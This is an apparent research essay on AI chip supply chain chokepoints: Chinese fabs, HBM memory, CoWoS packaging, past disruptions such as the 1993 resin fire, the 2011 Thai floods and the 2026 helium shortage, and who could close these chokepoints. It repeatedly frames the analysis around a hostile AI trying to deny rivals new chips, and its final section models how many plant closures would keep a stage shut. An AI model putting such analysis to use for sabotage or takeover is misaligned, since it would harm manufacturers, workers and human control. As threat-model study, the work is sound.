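This account leaves out China, which is building its own supply chain. Scher and colleagues mention this as a caveat to their claim that the AI chip industry is narrow, since Chinese firms already produce some notable AI chips. Closing every leading-edge fab in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Japan would therefore not stop the supply of new AI chips altogether.

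For processors, China relies mainly on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), its largest foundry. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* describes SMIC as a large producer at mature nodes and some advanced ones. According to the paper, China's equipment and design industry is growing fast, but the country is still constrained in several advanced segments.

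Lithography is one reason. Until China builds its own EUV machine, its fabs have to print their finest patterns with repeated DUV exposures, a slow and wasteful method that can reach 7 nm and perhaps 5 nm.

Memory may be an even tighter constraint. None of the three established makers of HBM is Chinese, and new American export controls largely closed the Chinese market to them after 2024. Chinese buyers stocked up first, and Epoch AI estimates that Samsung alone shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024. That would be enough for 875,000 accelerators if each used eight stacks. Chinese firms may have used up much of this stock by now, and once it is gone they will need memory from Chinese factories or smugglers.

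Chips from this chain would mostly fall outside a strict definition of frontier accelerators, which use 5 nm-class processes or smaller. An AI that wanted no rivals would still have reason to count them, because a rival could be built with weaker chips. If a Chinese chip did a third of the work of Nvidia's best, a developer could connect three times as many and pay for the extra electricity, although connecting very large numbers of chips reduces efficiency.

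China's fabs still rely on imported DUV machines, and they would eventually run into trouble if ASML could no longer supply parts. But they could keep running for some time after TSMC, Samsung and Intel had stopped, so stopping all production of new AI chips would mean stopping them too. If they were the last large source of these chips, China's government would have strong reasons to expand them and guard them closely.

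## High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging: the stages with least slack

If a leading-edge fab closed, accelerator designers could try to get wafers that would otherwise have become phone chips. They have almost no such reserve of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging, because AI chips already use nearly all of both. Losing a modest share of either would reduce accelerator shipments, but shipments would stop only if nearly all of either were lost.

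### How memory makers build a stack

An HBM stack begins as wafers of DRAM. The memory maker cuts thousands of vertical holes through each chip and fills them with metal so that signals and power can pass through the silicon. It then thins the chips, stacks them and bonds each one to the chip below, usually with heat and pressure. The lowest chip, called the base die, passes data between the memory and the processor.

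The bandwidth of a stack follows from its wiring:

Bandwidth = number of data wires × speed of each wire

Each stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data wires. According to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026), Samsung runs each wire at 11.7 gigabits a second. That gives each stack a bandwidth of about 3 terabytes a second. HBM3E, the previous generation, has half as many wires and a top speed of 9.6 gigabits a second per wire, or about 1.2 terabytes a second per stack.

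Stacks are hard to make because one bad chip or joint can ruin the whole stack. If each chip has a probability p of working and bonding properly, a stack of n chips works with probability pⁿ. At 97 percent per chip, 69 percent of twelve-chip stacks would work, and 61 percent of sixteen-chip stacks. A new manufacturer at 90 percent per chip would get only 28 percent of its twelve-chip stacks to work.

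SK Hynix has more experience with HBM than any other company, but it still loses about a third of the HBM4 it starts making. 조 reports in *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다* that the company's HBM4 yield recently reached the mid-60s percent, counting every loss from the first DRAM step to the final test. Raising the yield from 60 to 65 percent produces 8.3 percent more memory from the same equipment, so a good part of the industry's growth comes from engineers finding faults.

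Taller stacks will be harder still, because heat from the lower chips has to escape through the upper ones. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes Samsung research on the problem. Stacks of 16 chips are still manageable, but stacks of 20 or 24 will need new methods, such as joining copper directly to copper.

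HBM also depends on leading-edge fabs for its base dies. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies on its own 4 nm process. For later generations, TSMC plans to make base dies on a version of its 3 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. A disaster at TSMC's fabs could therefore reduce the supply of some HBM, even if every memory plant kept running.

### How CoWoS joins the memory to the processor

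In the basic version of CoWoS, a fab first prints wiring on a silicon wafer to make the interposers. Bonding machines then precisely place the processor chips and HBM stacks on each interposer. The assembly goes onto a larger board of organic material, and TSMC or a partner tests the result. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large processor chips and eight HBM3E stacks in one package.

A packaging company can't keep a stock of standard interposers. Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* explains that each interposer has to match the number, size and position of the chips on it, as well as their power supply and heat. A lithography machine can print an area of only 26 by 33 millimetres in one exposure, so the fab prints larger interposers in sections and stitches the wiring together. TSMC now produces packages with 5.5 times the single-exposure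 area and up to 12 HBM stacks. By 2029 it expects to exceed 14 times that area, with up to 24 stacks.

Packaging mistakes are expensive because they ruin finished parts. TSMC claims a yield of more than 98 percent for its 5.5-times packages. If a less experienced company managed 80 percent on a package like Blackwell, it would waste 40 good processor chips and 160 good memory stacks for every 100 packages it started, compared with four and 16 at 98 percent. An accelerator designer already short of HBM would be reluctant to move to that company, even if its bonding lines were idle.

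Testing is also getting slower. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, Hopper, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. A replacement packaging line would need enough test equipment to keep up.

### Three memory makers and one main packager

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make essentially all HBM outside China. The research firm Counterpoint tracks their shares by revenue. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) gives its latest measured figures, for the second quarter of 2026. The table adds earlier quarters from 박, with Micron's 2025 share calculated as the remainder. The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.

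| Quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 64% | 15% | about 21% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

Samsung may since have taken the lead. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion. Bernstein based this on regional export statistics, but 조 found that people in the industry still expected SK Hynix to come first. Either way, the shares are becoming more equal. A year earlier, losing the largest supplier would have removed nearly two-thirds of the world's HBM by value, whereas now it would remove about half.

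The remaining suppliers could help fill the gap because HBM follows a common standard. Ahmad and colleagues note that any maker's standard stack should work with any processor built to the same specification. But each maker also has to pass the customer's tests, which can take months. SK Hynix's HBM4 was delayed in 2026 after trouble with the timing of data signals, according to the research firm TrendForce. 김's *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중* reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in June 2026 that all three makers were qualified and producing HBM4. Losing one supplier would therefore leave Nvidia short of stacks, but it could still build the same accelerators.

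Later generations may be less flexible. Nvidia has announced that its Feynman chips will use custom HBM, in which the base die takes over some of the processor's work. This could free space on the processor, since Ahmad and colleagues estimate that circuits for HBM take up about 16 percent of the Rubin processor's area. But a stack made for one company's processor may not fit another's, and each memory maker would have to qualify its own version.

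In packaging there is no comparable group of suppliers, since TSMC has about 90 percent of the market on Akimitsu's figures.

### How small a loss would cut output

Because the four largest designers used over 90 percent of HBM and CoWoS supply in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, they could make up for losing only about a tenth of either stage, even if the other customers gave up everything they had. Beyond that, their output would have to fall:

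AI output that survives = share of the stage still working / share of the stage that AI normally uses

The result can't exceed 100 percent. The table applies this formula to each stage separately and assumes that AI gets all the remaining capacity. It uses 12 percent for logic and 90 percent for HBM. For CoWoS it uses the midpoint of Epoch AI's later estimate of 80 to 85 percent, which describes the market after TSMC expanded.

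| Share of the stage lost | AI output if the loss is in logic | In CoWoS | In HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 91% | 83% |
| 50% | 100% | 61% | 56% |
| 75% | 100% | 30% | 28% |
| 90% | 83% | 12% | 11% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For packaging and HBM, the table probably understates the harm from small losses. Epoch says both go almost exclusively into AI products, so some of the "other customers" must be smaller AI chip companies. Nvidia might avoid a cut by taking their share, but the world would still get fewer AI chips.

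For HBM, it may be too pessimistic about what memory makers could do in a few months. The three firms have large DRAM fabs that mostly serve other products. 권 reports that SK Hynix moved some DRAM capacity from HBM to ordinary memory for servers and phones when its HBM4 was late. Moving capacity the other way should be possible, but only if there are enough machines to stack the extra chips. A loss of DRAM wafers would therefore be easier to make up than a loss of stacking lines.

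A complete halt is much harder to cause than a cut. If SK Hynix and Samsung both stopped production, Micron would still supply its 18 percent of the market. By the same formula, that would support about a fifth of normal AI output, treating revenue as a rough guide to quantity. A complete halt would require all three firms to stop, and two are based in South Korea and the third in the United States.

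Packaging comes closer to the strong form of the argument, at least if we count firms rather than plants. Without TSMC, about a tenth of packaging capacity would remain, and not all of that could handle Nvidia's designs. A rival would receive few new accelerators beyond those already on their way.

### From a packaging shortage to a shortage of everything

When packaging was the bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC responded by expanding quickly. Its capacity grew almost fivefold, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

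Memory then became the constraint, and the four designers took nearly all HBM in the second half of 2025. Their spending on components rose by roughly $30 billion that year, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of their component spending. Epoch AI reports that customers had offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines.

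By late 2026 it was hard to say which stage was tightest. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC was short of capacity in packaging and in both its newest logic processes. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC Taps GlobalFoundries In $2B AI Chip Deal* cites a Counterpoint estimate that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand would be about 20 percent in 2026 and 10 percent in 2027. In memory, SK Hynix's customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply, and Samsung had effectively sold all its HBM for 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*.

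In early 2025, a fire in an HBM plant might not have reduced accelerator output, because packaging was already limiting it. But when every stage is running near capacity, a loss at any of them reduces shipments, and the other stages can only accumulate unfinished parts. Epoch expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

### Making sense of the capacity estimates

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, and estimates for the next few years look inconsistent. Tom's Hardware reports industry estimates of more than 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarises a Taiwanese report, gives 130,000 by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028.

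| Date | Wafers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| During 2026 | over 106,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |
| During 2027 | 227,000 (target) | Tom's Hardware |
| 2028 | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

The two figures for 2026 are consistent if the lower one is an average for the year. Capacity that rose steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 would average 100,000, close to the 106,000 that Tom's Hardware gives.

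The figures for 2027 are harder to reconcile. Steady growth from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028 would put capacity at 195,000 at the end of 2027, well short of 227,000. The 2027 and 2028 figures could both be right if TSMC did most of its expansion in 2027 and then slowed down. But it would have to add almost 100,000 wafers a month in one year, about three times what it added in 2025, and some tools take up to eight months to arrive, so the 2027 target seems more likely to slip than the 2028 one.

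The number of accelerators also won't grow in proportion to the number of wafers. A standard 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. By area alone, it can fit at most 15 of TSMC's current largest interposers, but fewer than six of the size planned for 2028. If every customer moved to the larger size, twice as many wafers would yield about a fifth fewer packages, though each would hold much more processor and memory. The actual effect will be smaller because many customers will stay with smaller packages.

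TSMC's growth suggests that packaging would be quicker to rebuild than leading-edge logic. It added about 32,000 wafers a month of packaging capacity during 2025. If it lost all its packaging plants and could rebuild at that rate, it would return to its late-2024 capacity in a little over a year, whereas a new fab takes two to four years. This assumes that TSMC would still have its engineers and would have buildings ready, but after such a loss it might have neither.

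### Packaging outside Taiwan

In September 2026 TSMC was still flying wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, because all of its own packaging capacity was in Taiwan, according to TecnoAndroid. Hardwareluxx's *GlobalFoundries fertigt für TSMC zukünftig Silicon Interposer* describes the same arrangement in October for the 4 nm wafers TSMC makes in Arizona for Nvidia and AMD. The Arizona fab therefore protects much less against the loss of Taiwan than its logic output suggests, because it could go on making processors but would have to send them to another packager.

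TSMC plans to offer CoWoS in Arizona before 2029. Amkor has a ten-year agreement with TSMC and is due to begin production there in early 2028. Tom's Hardware writes that Amkor is building the plant, but Hardwareluxx says that construction had not begun. If Hardwareluxx is right, Amkor has little more than a year to build and equip the plant, and early 2028 looks ambitious.

GlobalFoundries agreed in October 2026 to make interposers for TSMC in New York State, with volume production starting to ramp up in the first half of 2028. The five-year deal is worth $2 billion, but neither company has said how many interposers it covers. GlobalFoundries makes no leading-edge logic, so the deal suggests that a good older fab can make interposers. This makes the interposer easier to replace than the bonding and testing that follow, which the deal does not include. The deal covers only CoWoS-S, which uses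 a full silicon interposer. Nvidia's Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, which puts small pieces of silicon only where the wiring has to be densest.

Even if all these plans succeed, American packaging lines would at first have to import their memory from Asia. Micron and SK Hynix intend to assemble HBM in the United States before the end of the decade. 김 reports that Micron also expects a packaging plant in Singapore to add to its HBM output from the first half of 2027.

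#### Intel and the packaging specialists

Intel offers the most serious alternative to CoWoS. Its method, EMIB, replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges embedded in the organic board under the chips, so dense wiring runs only where two chips meet. The newest version, EMIB-T, also sends power up through the bridges, as HBM4 and its successors require. Intel says this reduces the voltage lost on the way to the chips by 68 to 80 percent.

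Ahmad and colleagues expect Google to use Intel's EMIB-T packaging in the ninth generation of its TPU accelerator. They consider EMIB-T the most credible rival to TSMC's CoWoS for large accelerators, but still behind it in several respects. TSMC has years of volume production experience that Intel lacks. When Intel presented its progress at a conference, its largest sample package was visibly warped.

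Taiwanese analysts estimate that Intel's planned EMIB-T capacity will be equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028, according to TecnoAndroid. The 2028 figure is only about a sixth of TSMC's planned capacity for that year, but it is slightly more than TSMC's entire capacity at the end of 2024, when the world was already building very large AI data centres. If Intel meets that forecast and designers have already prepared versions of their chips for Intel, losing all of TSMC's packaging in 2028 would set the industry's volume back several years but not stop production.

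Borecraft's *AMD scales bridge packaging to route around TSMC’s CoWoS bottleneck* (2026) describes another approach, in which AMD places a silicon bridge on top of a standard substrate and outside packaging companies do the assembly on types of production line they already have. Amkor and ASE, the Taiwanese company that owns SPIL, are also getting more work from customers who can't find room at TSMC. These companies give the industry somewhere to expand, but their capacity is filling up too.

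### Could designers do without HBM or CoWoS?

Nvidia already sells powerful chips that use neither high-bandwidth memory (HBM) nor advanced packaging. Its gaming cards use GDDR, a fast kind of DRAM that sits in separate chips around the processor on an ordinary circuit board. The RTX 5090, a leading card from 2025, has 512 data wires that each carry 28 gigabits a second, for a total bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes a second. Eight stacks of HBM3E provide up to 9.8 terabytes a second. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, a ninth as much as Nvidia's B300.

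How much performance this costs depends on the work. A processor can fetch data and calculate at the same time, so each step takes about as long as the slower of the two:

Time for a step = the larger of (calculating time, fetching time)

Suppose an accelerator with HBM needs 60 milliseconds to calculate a step and 10 to fetch the data, which it does while it calculates. With GDDR at the gaming card's speed, fetching would take about 55 milliseconds, and the step would still take 60. If the calculation needed only 5 milliseconds, the slower memory would lengthen the step from 10 milliseconds to 55. Training on large batches of data is closer to the first case, because the processor uses each number many times after fetching it, while writing a reply for a single user is closer to the second.

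The smaller memory causes trouble in both cases. A developer would need about nine gaming cards to hold what fits in one B300, and those cards would have to exchange results over much slower connections. For the largest models, this could reduce performance more than the loss of bandwidth would. Such hardware could still do a lot of AI work, so a rival that lost access to HBM would be weaker but would still have chips to use.

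But the substitute memory would come from the same companies. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together had about 90 percent of the whole DRAM market in early 2026. If an accident destroyed only their stacking lines, their fabs could make more GDDR, but losing the DRAM fabs would eliminate most GDDR too. Ordinary memory is already scarce. 조 reports in *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성* that DRAM revenue rose 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while the amount of memory shipped rose only about 4 percent, and that large new fabs will not open until 2028.

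A designer who kept all the memory on the processor, as Cerebras has done, would avoid the memory shortage but face a shortage of logic wafers.

Replacing CoWoS while keeping HBM would reduce performance less. The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York* cites a report that practically every chip with HBM needs some kind of interposer or bridge, so a plain circuit board would not be enough. But the interposer can be organic instead of silicon. Organic interposers are cheaper but have coarser wiring, a limit the chip designer Marvell has shown how to work around. Its design uses 1,024 wires at 32 gigabits a second each to carry as much data as 2,048 wires at 16, about 4.1 terabytes a second for each stack.

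In theory, then, simpler packaging need not reduce bandwidth. But Marvell's approach would take time to adopt, because it requires a custom base die in every memory stack and a processor designed to match. Chipmakers could not switch any accelerator now in production to it after a disaster.

Organic interposers and bridges still need a large organic substrate underneath, as CoWoS does. Borecraft reports that three Taiwanese suppliers had already sold out of the kind AMD's bridges use, with orders stretching into 2028 and 2029.

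## What past disruptions of chip production show

Chipmakers and their suppliers have lost plants to fires, floods and earthquakes, and in 2026 a war cut off their supply of one material. These events are the best available evidence on whether anything could replace lost plants in time. They need careful interpretation, because most affected ordinary memory chips or a supplier's product rather than frontier AI chips, and prices often changed much more than output did.

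### The resin fire of 1993

On 4 July 1993 an explosion stopped a Japanese plant where Sumitomo Chemical made an epoxy resin for chip packages. Reports disagree about how much of the world's supply this removed. The next day the Los Angeles Times' *Explosion Destroys Tokyo Semiconductor-Material Factory* (1993) put it at more than half, and a month later Tech Monitor put it at 60 percent. A much later analysis on StorageNewsletter says over 90 percent, but it gets the year wrong. It also describes a resin that fixes memory chips in their packages, while the 1993 reports describe one for the plastic housing. The later analysis may mean a narrower product or may be mistaken, so 60 percent is the safer figure.

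Sumitomo and most chip companies each had one or two months of resin in stock. If Sumitomo's stock had filled the gap first, and customers had then used theirs to cover a 60 percent loss, the industry could have kept going for roughly 80 to 160 days without substitutes. Sumitomo took about five months, or 150 days, to restart, so on these rough numbers stocks alone would have covered the gap only in the best case. When Sumitomo restarted, an American trade association said this would head off a shortage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*.

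Substitutes also existed, although it is unclear how useful they were. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes the analyst Jim Handy, who says the industry identified abundant alternatives within a week, but Sumitomo said in August that it was having trouble finding a new source. Both could be true, because finding a resin that ought to work is much quicker than qualifying it and then buying hundreds of tons every month.

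Memory prices rose long before anyone ran out of resin. Tech Monitor reported that distributors quoted $65 to $72 for a one-megabyte module that had cost $33 early the week before. Average spot prices, which buyers without contracts pay, later reached $89 per megabyte, up from $39 four weeks earlier. Large computer makers paid less, an average of $55, up from $37 in May. Buyers and speculators were bidding for chips because they expected a shortage, so the price rise is a poor measure of how many chips the industry lost to the fire.

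The memory shortage lasted until the end of 1995, two years after Sumitomo restarted. Branwen points to a flat stretch in long-run memory prices from about 1993 to 1997 and suggests that the fire had lasting effects. Handy's explanation seems better. He says a shortage was already developing, the fire quickly made it worse, and other factors kept it going. Memory was again scarce in late 2026, so even a small accident could have set off a similar panic.

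### The Thai floods and the two-year setback

In October 2011, floods struck a part of Thailand that was home to about a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing. Western Digital, one of the largest drive makers, restarted one flooded plant in December, but other plants were not due to restart until March 2012. Industry shipments took until September 2012 to recover, almost a year after the floods.

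Branwen used drive prices to estimate how much progress the floods cost. He assumed that prices halve every year, a trend known as Kryder's law. In March 2011 he had bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51, so a year later he expected to get three terabytes for about $50. The cheapest three-terabyte drive he could find cost $200. The setback is the number of halvings between the two prices, at one year each:

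Setback = log₂(actual price / expected price) = log₂(200 / 50) = 2 years

This measurement comes from one shop about five months after the floods, when supply was still short. If the damage had been temporary, prices should later have fallen unusually fast until they returned to the old trend. Branwen looked for such a fall and didn't find one. In August 2012 a dollar bought 20 gigabytes. He predicted about 79 gigabytes per dollar for August 2014, but the actual figure was 33. The backup company Backblaze, which buys drives in bulk, had to wait until September 2013 to pay as little per gigabyte as it had just before the floods.

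Branwen himself raises a rival explanation. Drive makers had been merging until only three were left, and fewer competitors means less pressure to cut prices. Seagate and Western Digital were absorbing large acquisitions during the same period.

Backblaze's figures help to separate the two explanations. In the two years to January 2011, before the floods, its cost per gigabyte fell by 45 percent, much slower than Kryder's law. In the two years from August 2012, the prices Branwen tracked fell by 39 percent. The comparison is rough because Backblaze buys in bulk and Branwen's prices come from a shop. But it suggests that prices went back to falling at nearly their old speed from a higher starting point, as expected after a one-time loss that was never made up.

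From January 2015 to January 2017, Backblaze's cost fell only 26 percent. The floods are a poor explanation for a slowdown that late, and mergers or technical limits are better ones. So the floods may well have delayed the fall in prices by about two years, but Branwen's case that they permanently slowed progress is weak.

Hard drives differ from chips, and an AI developer short of accelerators would care more about quantity than price. Losing the use of these plants held back the supply of hard drives for about eleven months.

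### Fires, power cuts and earthquakes at fabs

A fab that restarts quickly can still lose a lot of production. After a power cut in 2010, a Toshiba fab that made flash memory, the kind that stores data in phones, was back at full operation in two days. Two days is about 2 percent of a quarter, but the incident reduced production for the quarter by 20 percent and world production by 7.5 percent, probably because the power cut ruined partly finished wafers. Another power cut, in 2019, reduced the world's flash memory production for that quarter by an estimated 16 percent.

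Accelerators would have the same problem, since a leading-edge wafer can spend up to four months in the fab. A fab that lost every wafer in progress could restart within a week and still ship nothing for months.

A fire at an SK Hynix memory plant in China in September 2013 did more lasting damage. Evertiq (2013) put the plant's share of the world's DRAM wafers at more than 10 percent, and IndustryWeek put its share of supply at almost one sixth. Spot prices rose by about 20 percent. The analysis on StorageNewsletter warned that shipments might take two or three quarters to recover if the fire was in a clean room.

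The fire damaged a clean room, but the forecast soon improved. DIGITIMES reported that SK Hynix was likely to return to full capacity between November and early January, two to four months after the fire. It expected world DRAM capacity to fall by only 5.7 percent in the fourth quarter and thought prices were unlikely to rise further, since computer makers were about to buy less anyway. A similar loss in late 2026 would not have coincided with such a drop in demand.

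Renesas, a large Japanese supplier of chips for cars, had a fire in March 2021, during a worldwide shortage of those chips. It restarted production after about a month and needed about three months to return to its earlier output. It had a lot of help with the repairs from people sent by carmakers and equipment companies.

Earthquakes are a better test of what happens when many plants stop at once. The September 1999 earthquake in Taiwan interrupted production across the island's chip industry, and TSMC took roughly two weeks to restore most of its output. After the April 2024 earthquake, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its equipment running again within ten hours. Memory makers took longer, but I-Connect007's *DRAM Manufacturers Gradually Resume Production* reports an estimate that the earthquake would reduce global DRAM output for the quarter by less than 1 percent. TSMC put its losses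 from the January 2025 earthquake at about NT$5.3 billion, roughly 0.6 percent of its revenue for the quarter.

These earthquakes hit several companies' plants at once, but most were only lightly damaged. They show that an industry can restart many working fabs quickly, but not how fast it could replace fabs that no longer worked.

### Accidents at suppliers

Accidents further up the supply chain have so far had even less effect on chip output. A fire in January 2022 damaged part of the Berlin plant where ASML makes components for its lithography machines. ASML expected no significant effect on the number of machines it would deliver that year.

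In August 2025 a fire damaged one of two production lines at a Japanese plant that makes nitrogen trifluoride, a gas used to clean chipmaking equipment, and authorities suspended operations. Kioxia, a memory maker that buys from the plant, saw no immediate effect on its production, according to Claims Journal's *Japan Gas Plant Fire Spurs Fears of Chip Supply Chain Disruption* (2025).

In September 2024, a storm flooded Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina whose mines supply unusually pure quartz. Other companies make this quartz into crucibles, in which wafer makers melt silicon before growing it into crystals. An impure crucible would contaminate the silicon. Contrary to a popular claim prompted by the storm, most of the silicon in the world's chips does not come from Spruce Pine. Silicon comes from quartz, which, as Akimitsu notes, is one of the most common minerals in the Earth's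 crust.

The crucibles wear out, so a long closure could still have caused serious trouble for wafer makers. But the larger of the two mining companies was producing and shipping again about two weeks after the storm, far too soon to show how well other quartz could have replaced the mines' quartz.

### The helium shortage of 2026

The war with Iran has tested chipmakers for much longer. They use helium to cool wafers, among other things, and have no easy substitute. Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025, or a third, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. In early 2026 the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz trapped that supply in the Gulf, and Iranian strikes damaged the complex that produces it.

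The closure removed far more helium from the market than the damage did. Qatar said the damage would reduce its yearly helium exports by 14 percent and could take up to five years to repair, according to the Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*. Since Qatar supplies a third of the world's helium, that reduction is less than 5 percent of world supply. The rest of the lost supply was helium that Qatar could have sold if ships had been able to leave.

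By October 2026 the strait was still not back to normal. EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026) reports that state-owned QatarEnergy had extended its release from delivery contracts into early December. The company's chief executive said normal operations could return within weeks of the strait reopening, though about 17 percent of its gas capacity would stay out of use for three to five years.

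Chipmakers in East Asia were badly exposed because they relied heavily on gas from Qatar. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases, including helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier. The Korea Herald's *Iran tensions rattle chip supply chains, raise gas risks* reports that South Korean manufacturers got 64.7 percent of their helium from Qatar. Recycling could meet only about a fifth of their needs, and approving gas from a new supplier can take months.

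Samsung and SK Hynix held four to six months of helium, according to a supplier quoted in Deccan Herald's *Helium Crisis Fear?*. If they lost 64.7 percent of their supply and replaced none of it, that stock would last about six to nine months, or until between September and December. Tom's Hardware, however, warned in March that the helium shortage would affect fabs within weeks.

They did find replacements. By July the United States had become the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reports that American exports were up 70 percent by October and that spot prices had tripled.

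Chipmakers could get this helium partly because other users went without. The semiconductor industry uses about a fifth of the world's helium, so even with a third of supply gone, more than three times what it needs remained. Chipmakers could get enough if they outbid other users and found gas of the right purity. A University of Chicago laboratory's supplier told it to expect half of the helium it had used the year before, and the laboratory had to decide which machines to give up. Polar, an American chipmaker with three helium suppliers, was also rationed by one of them.

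There is little sign that the shortage reduced leading-edge chip output. In April, TSMC said it had safety stocks and several suppliers and expected no near-term impact (ARY News, *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'*, 2026). It did expect some gases and chemicals to cost more, which could reduce its profit margins (Avcıoğlu, *TSMC no prevé que la guerra en Oriente Medio interrumpa el suministro*, 2026). Six months later, TSMC announced its highest quarterly profit yet. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a dip in gross margin to growing shipments of 2 nm chips and does not mention helium in its summary of the results.

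A record profit is indirect evidence about production, because a company can earn more while making fewer chips if prices rise enough. Some other firms in the chip supply chain said as early as March that the war was starting to affect production. By October some helium suppliers were drawing on their reserves, so the worst of the shortage could still have been ahead. The American government added helium to its list of critical materials that month, according to La Nación's *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*.

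### Repairs that relied on the rest of the industry

The share of supply lost turns out to be a poor guide to how long customers go short.

| Event | Supply affected | Restart | Full recovery | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resin fire, 1993 | 50–60% of one resin | About five months | Soon after the restart | Memory spot prices more than doubled |
| Thai floods, 2011 | About 25% of hard drives | Two months for the first plant | Eleven months | Two years to return to the old level |
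| SK Hynix fire, 2013 | 10–16% of DRAM | Partly within days | Two to four months | Spot prices rose about 20% |
| Gulf war, 2026 | About a third of helium | Incomplete by October | Up to five years for damaged plants | Spot prices tripled |

The resin fire removed the largest share, but it seems to have reduced output less than the floods did. Chipmakers had stocks to use while Sumitomo rebuilt, whereas drive makers lost their own factories. Akimitsu cites research by Barrot and Sauvagnat showing that, across industries, natural disasters at suppliers cause large losses for their customers mainly when the input is specialised and hard to replace. HBM and CoWoS packaging are such inputs, so the mild effects of the helium shortage may be a poor guide to how losing them would affect production.

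In every case, most of the industry was still working, and it could sell substitutes, build replacement machines and send engineers. That help would be much harder to get if many plants needed it at once. Suppose a badly damaged fab needs ten new EUV machines. At its recent rate of 17 a quarter, ASML could supply one such fab in under two months if other customers gave up their places in the queue. Supplying ten would take almost a year and a half, not counting installation, and longer if ASML had also lost capacity.

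Money would probably be less of an obstacle than it once was. Branwen doubted whether a foundry could survive losing one or two fabs when TSMC's yearly revenue was about $14 billion. TSMC took in $35.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone and planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year. It could afford to replace several fabs if the machines and people were available.

The people recovering from these accidents also had nobody working against them. Renesas's helpers could fix its plant without worrying that someone would damage it again, and Sumitomo's customers could turn to other suppliers that were safe. The Gulf war comes closest to a deliberate and lasting loss, but Iran was not trying to stop chip production, and chipmakers could turn to American helium, which Iran did not control. A hostile AI that wanted to keep a rival from getting new chips would have to stop people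 from finding alternative suppliers for as long as the rival remained a threat.

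## Who could seize or close the chokepoints

Someone who wanted a lasting halt in chip production would have to prevent the kind of recovery that followed past fires and earthquakes. They would have to put every supplier at some stage out of use, and do it before the surviving firms could guard their plants, spread production over more sites or replace what was lost. How hard this is depends on how long each closure lasts:

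Plants closed at one time = closures per month × months each closure lasts

Suppose a stage of chip production has ten plants. If each closed plant reopened after two weeks, roughly the time TSMC needed to restore most of its output after the 1999 earthquake, keeping all ten shut would take about twenty closures a month. If rebuilding took three years, one closure every three or four months would eventually be enough, but the tenth plant would close about three years after the first, giving its owner that long to protect it. A complete halt therefore requires long closures that happen close together.

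A government order can cover every plant in a country on the same day and last as long as the government enforces it. Few other actors can do anything similar.

### Small groups

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Branwen calls fabs highly vulnerable but does not think terrorists could use this to steer the industry. Protecting a fab against a small group costs very little compared with building it, and he expects that a first successful attack would quickly persuade the other owners to pay for protection. He compares this to how American airline passengers stopped cooperating with hijackers after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

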